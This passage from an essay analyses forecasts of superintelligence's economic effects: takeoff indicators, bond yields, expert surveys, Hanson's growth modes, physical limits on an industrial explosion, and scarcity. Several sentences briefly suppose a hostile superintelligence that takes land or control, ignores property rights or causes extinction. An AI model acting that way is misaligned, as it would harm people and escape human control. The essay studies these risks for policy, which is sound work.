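| Strong | capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output; growth of total factor productivity; growth of labour productivity; energy consumption; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
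| Contradictory | none |

The lab found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Of the three indicators it took from Nordhaus, two pointed towards a singularity, capital's share and information technology's share, but the third, productivity growth, didn't.

The two "strong" ratings aren't much of a sign that AI is about to take off. For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend from data up to 2019, then simulates what could have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the rest of the top 20 percent counts as mild. An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise at its old pace, and according to the lab's notes, both of these have done so. The increases may well matter for wages, but they began long before ChatGPT.

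If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would still have a one in five chance of at least a mild positive rating, so we should expect two or three such ratings by chance. Five indicators have one, but three of those involve software or computers and probably rise and fall together.

A tracker like this could detect a gradual takeoff after it had begun, but it would be nearly useless in an abrupt one because the lab averages each indicator over a year. Even if statisticians could measure growth every month, a jump from 2 to 30 percent would raise the one-year average to only 4.3 percent after the first month and 9 percent after the third, when a three-month takeoff would already be over.

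### What interest rates imply

Bond prices could give an earlier warning, because investors set them according to what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected superintelligence soon would demand higher interest rates, whether they thought it would bring great wealth or kill everyone. Their argument starts from a standard formula:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + θ × g.

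The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the expected growth of people's income. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When θ is 1, doubling your income halves the value of an extra dollar to you.

People have little reason to save now if they expect to be rich in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead, so in either case they will lend only at a high interest rate. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, the real rate is 3 percent when everyone expects 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction. It would be 31 percent if everyone expected 30 percent growth and no risk of extinction, and 13 percent if everyone expected 2 percent growth and a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction.

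Investors are unlikely to be that certain, so assigning superintelligence a probability is more realistic. Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years.

| What investors believe | Price today | Yearly real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will stay at 2 percent | $74 | 3.0% |
| There is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies before the bond pays | $59 | 5.3% |
| There is a 20 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent now | $61 | 5.1% |

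In the second row, investors pay 80 percent of the ordinary price because they have an 80 percent chance of being alive to collect. In the third row, they are certain to collect, but if the boom comes they will be about 14 times as rich as today, and another $100 will matter little to them. The two beliefs therefore have nearly the same effect on the price.

A rise of two percentage points in real interest rates would be easy to see but hard to interpret. The real rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if the borrowers expected only a profitable product. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found the ten-year real rate elevated in June 2026 but within the normal range.

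In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the formula, investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think that extreme outcomes were less likely. Yields would have risen if each release had persuaded investors that superintelligence was near. But yields respond to surprises, so an impressive model can still lower them if investors had expected a better one. There have also been few major releases, and other news moves bonds at the same time.

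The formula also leaves out a reason to save more. If people think AI will soon do all the work and they will have to live on whatever they own, they may save as much as they can, which would push interest rates down. Rates could therefore be low even if the belief that superintelligence is coming is fairly widespread, as long as enough of the believers are worried about their jobs.

### Can a trader profit from the end of the world?

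Market prices are usually good evidence because better-informed traders can make money by correcting them. This may not work for a sudden extinction. Suppose a trader is sure that everyone will die in five years. She could borrow the bond in the first row of the table, sell it for $74, and plan to buy it back after the price falls. If other investors share her fear next year, the price might drop to about $60 and she would make a good profit. If nobody else does until the last three seconds, she makes nothing and has paid the bond's owner fees for five years.

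She would do better to borrow money and spend it. With a ten-year loan of $100,000 and nothing due until the end, she could spend the money on holidays and never repay it. But banks require monthly payments and collateral, so she couldn't borrow much compared with her income. One person's spending also has no visible effect on the price of government bonds.

A trader who foresees a boom is in a better position to profit from her forecast than one who foresees extinction. She can sell bonds, buy shares in chip companies and expect to be alive when the investment pays off, provided her property rights still hold. Bond prices are therefore better evidence about explosive growth than about extinction.

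Ordinary savers can move interest rates without trying to make a trading profit. If tens of millions of people expected to die within ten years, many would stop paying into their pensions, and rates would rise. So present rates are decent evidence that few people with savings expect either outcome soon, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Bond prices reflect the chance of an abrupt arrival only to the extent that investors have thought about it.

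### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours, so respondents gave their answers more thought than people do in most opinion polls.

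Everyone gave a forecast for the economy overall and then one for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
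- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In each scenario, AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The next table gives median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth. Its "AI experts" group combines people from AI companies and AI policy.

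| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group forecasts growth near 30 percent. Even if AI surpasses people at most kinds of work by 2030, the typical economist expects growth two decades later to be about one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. That would be strong growth, but it has a precedent, since American growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. Many economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

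These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth models. In those models, growth can become explosive once machines replace labour, and a robot that can help in any factory and costs no more than a worker is close to such a machine. For growth to be 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, slow adoption or something else, perhaps regulation or public resistance, would still have to be holding it back some 15 years after such robots become available.

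Some respondents may also not have accepted the scenario as written. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from it usually assumed slower progress in robotics. They suspect that the charts of past growth shown in the survey biased answers towards the historical average.

The median forecasts also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 7 percent in the late 2040s, and the typical AI expert saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3 percent. A few experts forecast growth far above 10 percent.

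Experts who expected an abrupt arrival could have said so, but the survey made it awkward. Karger and colleagues flagged any growth forecast below minus 2 percent or above 30 percent as a possible typing error and asked the expert to check it. This was a sensible precaution, and experts could keep unusual answers. But explosive growth begins at about 30 percent, and extinction would reduce GDP by far more than 2 percent. How extreme a minority's views are also has little effect on the median. The survey is therefore good evidence that most experts expect AI to be a tool with moderate effects, but poor evidence about what would happen if they were wrong.

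Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagreed more about what would happen within a scenario than about which scenario would come true. The first kind of disagreement accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, and the second for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The economists' answers went against a claim the survey was designed in part to test, the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

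Part of that 16 percent may still reflect different assumptions about AI. The rapid scenario covers everything from a system slightly better than people to a superintelligence, so two economists who both imagine "rapid progress" may be imagining very different systems. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think its effect was small, because the respondents' written explanations described fairly similar capabilities. They may be right about the people they surveyed, but Yudkowsky and Acemoglu are less likely to have similar capabilities in mind.

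### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues instead offer three scenarios, which they say "are not predictions". In the modest scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as building and electrical work, is 34 percent higher.

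They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, their model produced roughly the substantial scenario. The public's expectations about AI may therefore imply larger economic effects than people realize, since members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast growth of only 2.4 percent when asked for a number. This comparison is only suggestive because the two surveys asked very different questions.

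In all three scenarios, almost all of AI's effect on the economy comes after 2027, so the economic data of 2026 would look much the same whether the United States was heading for the modest scenario or the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues similarly note that AI has had little visible effect on the labour market so far, which could mean that its effects will stay small or that they have barely begun.

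Their model largely excludes an abrupt arrival of superintelligence. It leaves out catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics, and they explain that it cannot produce a singularity because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent. The model also stops in 2030, so it excludes any superintelligence that arrives later. Fifteen percent is the fastest growth in the three scenarios, not an estimate of the most that a superintelligence could achieve.

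The Federal Reserve also has three scenarios, which its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In the first, growth stays above its long-run average, nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and workers share in the gains. In the second, growth also rises but automation pushes up unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows, then recovers without becoming more productive. IANS's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers* quotes Warsh calling them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts".

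CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* notes that Warsh uses "super intelligence" in its official sense. In all three scenarios companies own AI and use it to make things, and he insisted that "humans must be the deciders". He thus assumes that a superintelligence will not make its own decisions. This is understandable for a central banker, because the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if automation causes unemployment but cannot use them to stop a hostile superintelligence. Warsh did worry that people might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. He also said that American productivity growth had been fairly strong lately but had not clearly risen for good, which agrees with Stanford's neutral rating.

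### Why the published numbers are so far apart

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five scenarios for world GDP. One uses Acemoglu's small boost. Another uses a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. A third is Yudkowsky's sudden end, in which GDP follows a more ordinary AI scenario until 2030. The remark the paper quotes from Yudkowsky gives no date, so the only part of this scenario that an economist could check does not come from him.

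The next table puts these three beside the fastest forecasts and scenarios described above.

| Source | Growth | Abrupt arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | less than 0.07 points a year above trend, for ten years | assumed away |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% in 2045–49 | possible, but hidden by the median |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid scenario | 5.3% in 2045–49 | possible, but hidden by the median |
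| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 | left out of the model, which ends in 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more by about 2030 | included, as a boom |
| Yudkowsky | 5% until the end | included, as the end |

Much of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner arises because they are considering different kinds of AI. Acemoglu was estimating the effects of the AI of 2024.

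But some of the gap would remain even if everyone imagined the same AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts forecasters into three types, including "economic sceptics", who may expect very capable AI soon or late but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree more about the effects of AI than about its progress.

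The Asterisk essay on technologists and economists attributes their continued disagreement to different starting beliefs. That is probably right, but such differences usually shrink as evidence comes in, and the evidence so far fits each view almost equally well. Acemoglu expects little change in the growth statistics. Korinek and colleagues expect little before 2028 even in their extreme scenario, and Yudkowsky expects none until the end. Another year of 2.5 percent growth would give none of them a strong reason to change their minds.

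Two years of 10 percent growth would refute Acemoglu, make Moll and Imas's forecast look very bad and be hard for Yudkowsky to explain. But collecting two years of figures takes more than two years, because the American government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that if AI advances very quickly, governments may have little time to adjust their policies as evidence arrives. A takeoff that lasted a few months might end before the government had published GDP figures for the takeoff's first quarter.

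## What can still be said in advance if the arrival is abrupt?

If superintelligence arrived within a few months, before statisticians could measure any change, forecasters would have only the arguments they could make beforehand. Some of these come from earlier breaks in economic history or from physics. Others concern scarcity, averages over possible outcomes, or the years before the superintelligence exists. Any such statement is worth making only if it rules something out and someone can check it or act on it.

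### Extrapolating from earlier breaks

Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialized. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson uses these speedups to estimate what another would look like. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a fairly steady pace.

| Growth mode | Output doubled every | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
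|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | not given | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 so far |

Hanson concludes that if the next growth mode is also 60 to 250 times as fast as the last, the world economy will double every week to a month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit a faster estimate of industrial growth from his earlier work.

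*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a curve to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures rest on population estimates and the assumption that people lived near subsistence. The curve combines three exponential terms, one for each mode of growth. In the best fit, an economy fully in the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years. Growth sped up by roughly 150 to 240 times at each earlier break, including the one between the evolution of animal brains and the spread of human hunters. Another speedup of that size would reduce the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

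This range depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Hanson simply added up four exponential terms, the curve fitted almost as well, and the next doubling time came out anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online announcement dated 5 June, Hanson (1998) had put it between one month and four years. Four days earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he had used a model of saving and investment instead and concluded that very fast growth was about 150 years away. In the abstract of the final version of his paper, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

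The curves have a mixed record at predicting growth within a mode. Using data only up to 1900, the four-term curve predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-mode curve predicts 22-fold. The three-mode curve also implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. None of these tests involves a jump to a new mode, which is the event Hanson wants to predict.

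Three past jumps are also very few. If each jump is an independent draw from the same distribution, which is a generous assumption, the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four. It would then be larger or smaller than all three earlier jumps half the time, so Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks would have only an even chance of containing the answer. If we leave out animal brains and use two jumps, that chance falls to one in three.

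The same history can also look like one long acceleration. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, world output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0, then about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models this kind of acceleration with random shocks added to an equation of the form

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B,

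where Y is world output and s is a constant. He estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Output then becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He suggests that the result may only indicate a direction. Output could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. Dates predicted from such curves have been unreliable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the late 1960s, and the time world output takes to double has not kept shrinking since the 1970s.

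Better mathematics may not help much. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks we are in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth before modern times. Roodman, commenting on the essay, agreed that the data are so bad that elaborate equations may add little to an informal debate. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, though Hanson's figure is a reasonable best guess if they do.

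Hanson's forecast is specific and can be checked against output statistics, but there is little reason to rely on its number. The history is better evidence against the view that growth must stay at 2 or 3 percent, because growth has already sped up at least 60-fold twice.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas raised a more basic objection. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation called the Phillips curve. Suppose workers expect 2 percent inflation and agree to a 2 percent pay rise, but prices then rise by 5 percent. Labour has become cheaper for employers, so they hire more people. If a government tries to repeat this every year, workers learn to ask for 5 percent and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

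Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists should therefore base predictions on things the policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

Yudkowsky applies this to forecasts about AI. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power rising at its old pace even after computers had become far more powerful than human brains. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers cause the trend. If they started thinking a million times faster, it would make little sense to expect the next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half.

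The growth modes have the same weakness. Farming and industry changed how many people there were and how they shared ideas, but people still did the inventing. A superintelligence would take over that role, so the next break may have little in common with earlier ones.

Hanson defends his method as an "outside view", an estimate based on similar cases rather than the details of the present one. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip to the shops. Hanson adds that errors build up quickly when we reason about details, so for distant events we should rely on concepts that have worked for familiar events.

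Yudkowsky accepts forecasting from similar past cases for Christmas shopping, because one Christmas is much like another. He thinks it works badly when the new case differs from the past ones more than they differ from each other. People also choose different past cases, and the method doesn't determine which choice is right. Kurzweil compares the singularity with the history of computer chips, Hanson compares it with the rise of farming and industry, and one sceptic compares it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have all been wrong.

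The objection is convincing, but it doesn't provide an alternative growth estimate. Yudkowsky admits that his own approach yields only vague predictions, mainly that growth would be much faster than Hanson estimates. The Lucas critique therefore means that we can't be confident in any forecast of the growth rate, but it doesn't exclude any particular rate.

Even if superintelligence arrives abruptly, economic analysis can help with decisions by identifying which rules of thumb to distrust. For example, a finance ministry might expect tax revenue to grow as fast as output because it did when most income went to workers, who pay most of the tax in many countries. If that income shifted to the owners of machines, output could double while revenue fell. The ministry can fix this weakness in its tax system without knowing how fast output will grow.

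### How fast can machines build machines?

A superintelligence could change how people behave but not the laws of physics. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider how fast physical production could grow after an intelligence explosion. In an industrial explosion, robot factories build more and better robot factories, which build more still. They describe three stages:

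- **AI-directed human labour:** AI watches workers through phones and sensors and tells them what to do. Better workers, better-run companies and a larger manual workforce together raise physical output about tenfold.
- **Autonomous factories:** Robots replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles about once a year at first.
- **Nanotechnology:** Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows, and physical production could double in days or weeks.

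Davidson and Hadshar estimate the yearly doubling in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their factories and equipment. If all that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because new factories would be needed too, and building them quickly would cost more.

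In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. An invented economy with two products shows why those purchases matter. Making one machine a year takes half a machine and half a power station, and making one power station a year takes one machine. An economy with 200 machines and 100 power stations can therefore double both in a year. If engineers halve the machinery needed to make a machine, growth speeds up by only about 19 percent, because each new machine still requires half a power station.

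*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, adds cheaper equipment and other improvements and gives a central estimate of four to eight months. Forethought's introduction to an interview with him, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), describes yearly doubling as possible even with heavy regulation. A reader who shared the interview objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

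Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their estimates aren't strict limits. They base the fastest speeds on animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so it is evidently physically possible for complicated things to copy themselves that fast. But industry, unlike animals, would have to build things like chip factories to copy itself, and if one essential kind of equipment were much slower to make than the rest, it could delay everything else.

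Energy gives a firmer limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that about 12,000 trillion watts would warm the Earth by 7°C even if the fuel released no greenhouse gases. That is 600 times present use, or a little over nine doublings.

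| Energy use doubles every | Time until waste heat warms the Earth by 7°C |
|---|---|
| 35 years (2 percent growth) | 320 years |
| 2.6 years (30 percent growth) | 24 years |
| year | 9 years |
| six months | 4.6 years |
| two weeks | 4 months |

An economy in Hanson's next growth mode would therefore have to move into space, or grow without using more energy, within months of reaching full speed. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but sunlight is limited too. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is about 500 times today's energy use.

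A higher limit would not add much time. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers the point at which waste heat would make the Earth's surface as hot as boiling water. In a simple calculation that leaves out the greenhouse effect, reaching that point takes only about five more doublings than reaching the 7°C limit.

GDP can keep growing after energy use reaches its limit if people get more value from each unit of energy. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, estimate that 2 percent growth would reach the thermal limit within a few centuries at best, unless GDP can grow largely independently of energy use. If people got 100 times as much value from each unit of energy, output could grow 60,000-fold before waste heat warmed the Earth by 7°C. At one doubling a year, that would take 16 years, compared with nine if value per unit of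 energy stayed the same.

The 7°C limit also depends on somebody caring about the climate. People couldn't live comfortably on a planet that hot, but a superintelligence with no interest in people might accept the heat or cool its computers. It would then face higher limits, and could eventually build in space.

Physical limits are most informative about the first few months. If robots double once a year, their number grows by only 19 percent in three months. After a three-month takeoff, a superintelligence would probably still depend on machines that people had built. This rules out a world full of new robot cities by the end of the takeoff, unless the superintelligence quickly found a way to build very small machines that copy themselves quickly. Human workers directed by AI could raise output sooner, but only if they followed its instructions.

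We can set a much better upper limit on how much a superintelligence could produce in three months than on how much damage it could do, because the limits on building don't prevent destruction. A factory that takes two years to build can burn down in a night, and a virus copies itself using its victims' cells.

### What stays scarce becomes more valuable

The land, energy and matter within reach will be limited however fast machines multiply. Whatever stays scarce should become more valuable relative to whatever becomes abundant. For example, if factories produce ten times as many goods while the amount of land stays the same, and people keep spending the same share of their income on land, an acre will exchange for ten times as many goods as before.

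In general, if goods become m times as plentiful, the price of land relative to goods rises by a factor of m^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. With m = 10, the relative price rises 100-fold if σ is 0.5 but only about threefold if σ is 2. So the direction of the change is much easier to forecast than its size.

Even the direction of a price change depends on people still wanting the scarce thing. Chile once earned much of its income from natural nitrate, which farmers used as fertilizer and armies used for explosives. After German chemists learned to make the same compounds from air, Chile's exports collapsed, even though nitrate deposits were no less scarce. A forecast that land will become more valuable is therefore less useful to investors than it sounds, because land in central London might lose value if nobody worked in offices, while desert land with strong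 sunlight might gain it.

Particular materials may be scarce even though matter in general is not. Forethought's introduction to the Binder interview rejects raw materials as a hard barrier to growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. This needn't stop growth, because engineers would use less gold as its price rose. But it suggests that known gold deposits could become very valuable if they found no good replacement.

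Dollar prices are harder to forecast than relative prices. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on land and 90 percent on goods, and goods become ten times as plentiful. If the central bank keeps total spending constant, the dollar price of land stays the same and goods become 90 percent cheaper. If it keeps the average price level constant instead, the price of land rises about eightfold. Whether superintelligence would cause inflation therefore depends partly on what the central bank does, assuming one still exists.

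Each claim about scarcity needs particular institutions, and the list gets longer as the claim becomes more like an ordinary economic forecast.

| Claim | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Scarce resources gain value relative to abundant ones | somebody who wants both and has to choose |
| Land exchanges for more goods | at least two owners who trade |
| Landowners become richer | trade, and courts or an equivalent that protect their titles |
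| Interest rates rise | lenders, borrowers and enforceable debts |
| Land costs more dollars | property, trade and a currency that people still accept |
| Human wages rise or fall | employers and people who are free to work for them |

The claim in the first row holds even for a singleton, as the example of the planner's shadow price showed, but it gives a landowner no reason to expect any money. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson makes claims from further down the table. He expects owners of real estate and machine-making businesses to grow rich about as fast as the economy grows, and interest rates to be similarly high. Both claims could be true if the courts keep working. If a superintelligence takes the land, the land will still be scarce and valuable, but its former owners won't benefit from its value.

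Hanson is less definite about wages. He compares human tasks to land above a rising sea of machine ability. Machines take over the flooded tasks while the remaining tasks become more valuable, and wages can rise or fall until machines can do every task. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that the direction of wages depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kind of technology developed. A forecast of wages therefore needs more assumptions about institutions and the economy than a claim about scarcity does.

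### Averages over separate outcomes

Forecasters sometimes combine very different possibilities into an expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to 2 percent growth for ten years, a 15 percent chance to an economy ten times as large, and a 5 percent chance to no economy.

| Outcome after ten years | Probability | Output (today = 1) | Contribution to the average |
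|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 80% | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Tenfold boom | 15% | 10 | 1.50 |
| No economy | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | about 2.5 |

An economy 2.5 times as large as today's would require growth of about 9.5 percent a year for ten years. The forecaster doesn't think this will happen. In the most likely outcome, the economy is 1.25 times as large as today's, and in a boom it is 10 times as large.

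Many other beliefs give the same average. For instance, somebody who sees a 25 percent chance of a tenfold boom and a 75 percent chance of no economy also expects 2.5 times today's output. That person might not bother to pay into a pension, though the first forecaster sensibly would, and nobody could tell the two apart from the average alone.

The average also depends heavily on the size of the boom. If the boom makes the economy 100 times larger instead of ten times, with the same probability, the average rises from 2.5 to 16, even though nothing has changed in the 85 percent of cases without a boom. Since growth models don't give a reliable size for a boom, they don't give a reliable average either.

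Basing a decision on expected output alone can lead to absurd results. Suppose a government could lower the chance of no economy from 5 to 4 percent, and raise the chance of ordinary growth to 81 percent, by giving up 1 percent of output in every surviving outcome. Expected output would fall slightly, from 2.48 to 2.46, so a government that considered only this figure would refuse. But if "no economy" means that everyone is dead, the measure would save 80 million lives on average. If ministers had the probability of each outcome, they could weigh the lives saved against the lost output.

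GDP could also be zero because a superintelligence gave people everything they needed without markets, leaving nothing for statisticians to price. The average treats that utopia and extinction as equal, since GDP is zero in both. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* draws its scenarios in terms of GDP per person, but that doesn't solve the problem, because when no people are left the calculation divides zero by zero.

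Probabilities for separate outcomes are also easier to check than the average. Suppose one forecaster gives ordinary growth an 80 percent chance, another gives it 20 percent, and ordinary growth follows. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the first by four to one. One result can't show that 80 percent was exactly right, but forecasters who answer many such questions build up a record. The probability of extinction is useful only beforehand, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened.

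### Forecasts that end at the arrival

A forecaster can also limit the forecast to the period before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky expects that once an AI has advanced nanotechnology, what happens next will depend mainly on its preferences, and he considers its growth after that point mostly irrelevant to present-day policy. But companies, investors and governments will make many decisions before then, and ordinary economics may predict some of them quite well.

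In a June 1998 essay on the singularity, Hanson argued that competitors in a race start earlier and spend more than they would if they could all wait, because usually nobody owns the right to attempt a promising project. Suppose ten companies have an equal chance of building the first superintelligence, and each expects the winner to earn $10 trillion. Each company would be willing to spend up to $1 trillion for its one in ten chance, so together they could spend the full $10 trillion.

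If this argument is right, companies will spend heavily and earn poor average profits in the years before arrival, and they will be under pressure to shorten any testing that delays a launch. Outsiders could partly check this prediction in company accounts. A government could also act on it, for example by requiring every company to run the same tests, so that none falls behind by being careful. The prediction is weaker if the companies doubt that they could keep the profits from winning, since a superintelligence that took control wouldn't pay its investors.

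Forecasters can also predict who will own the data centres, power stations and company shares when superintelligence arrives. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so if superintelligence arrived next year, most of the computers available to it would be ones people already own or are building. An abrupt takeoff makes this forecast easier because ownership has little time to change.

Davidson and Hadshar warn that if the industrial explosion is fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Forecasting which country will lead could therefore be more useful to other governments than forecasting how fast its economy will grow. Those governments could use the time before superintelligence arrives to negotiate, build their own systems or ask for a share.

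A stake in AI companies might be much cheaper to buy before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the companies are worth $5 trillion and become worth 100 times as much. A public fund could buy 10 percent of them for $500 billion beforehand, but would need $50 trillion afterwards. The early price would be this low only if other investors had not foreseen the boom, since they would otherwise have bid it up. The shares would also have to be honoured after the arrival, and people who disagree about whether old wealth will still count disagree about exactly this.

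MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave every problem for a future superintelligence to solve, because some opportunities to act close early. One problem they discuss is how to allocate newly valuable resources in space. Countries might agree to share these resources while none knows which country will be able to reach them first. Once one country has the rockets and robots to do so, it has much less reason to agree.

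Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so a forecast for "the year before superintelligence" can't be assigned to a calendar year. A forecaster can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, for example "if superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2028, AI companies will have spent more on data centres that year than in 2027". People could check such forecasts every year and learn whose judgment to trust, at least about years in which superintelligence doesn't arrive.
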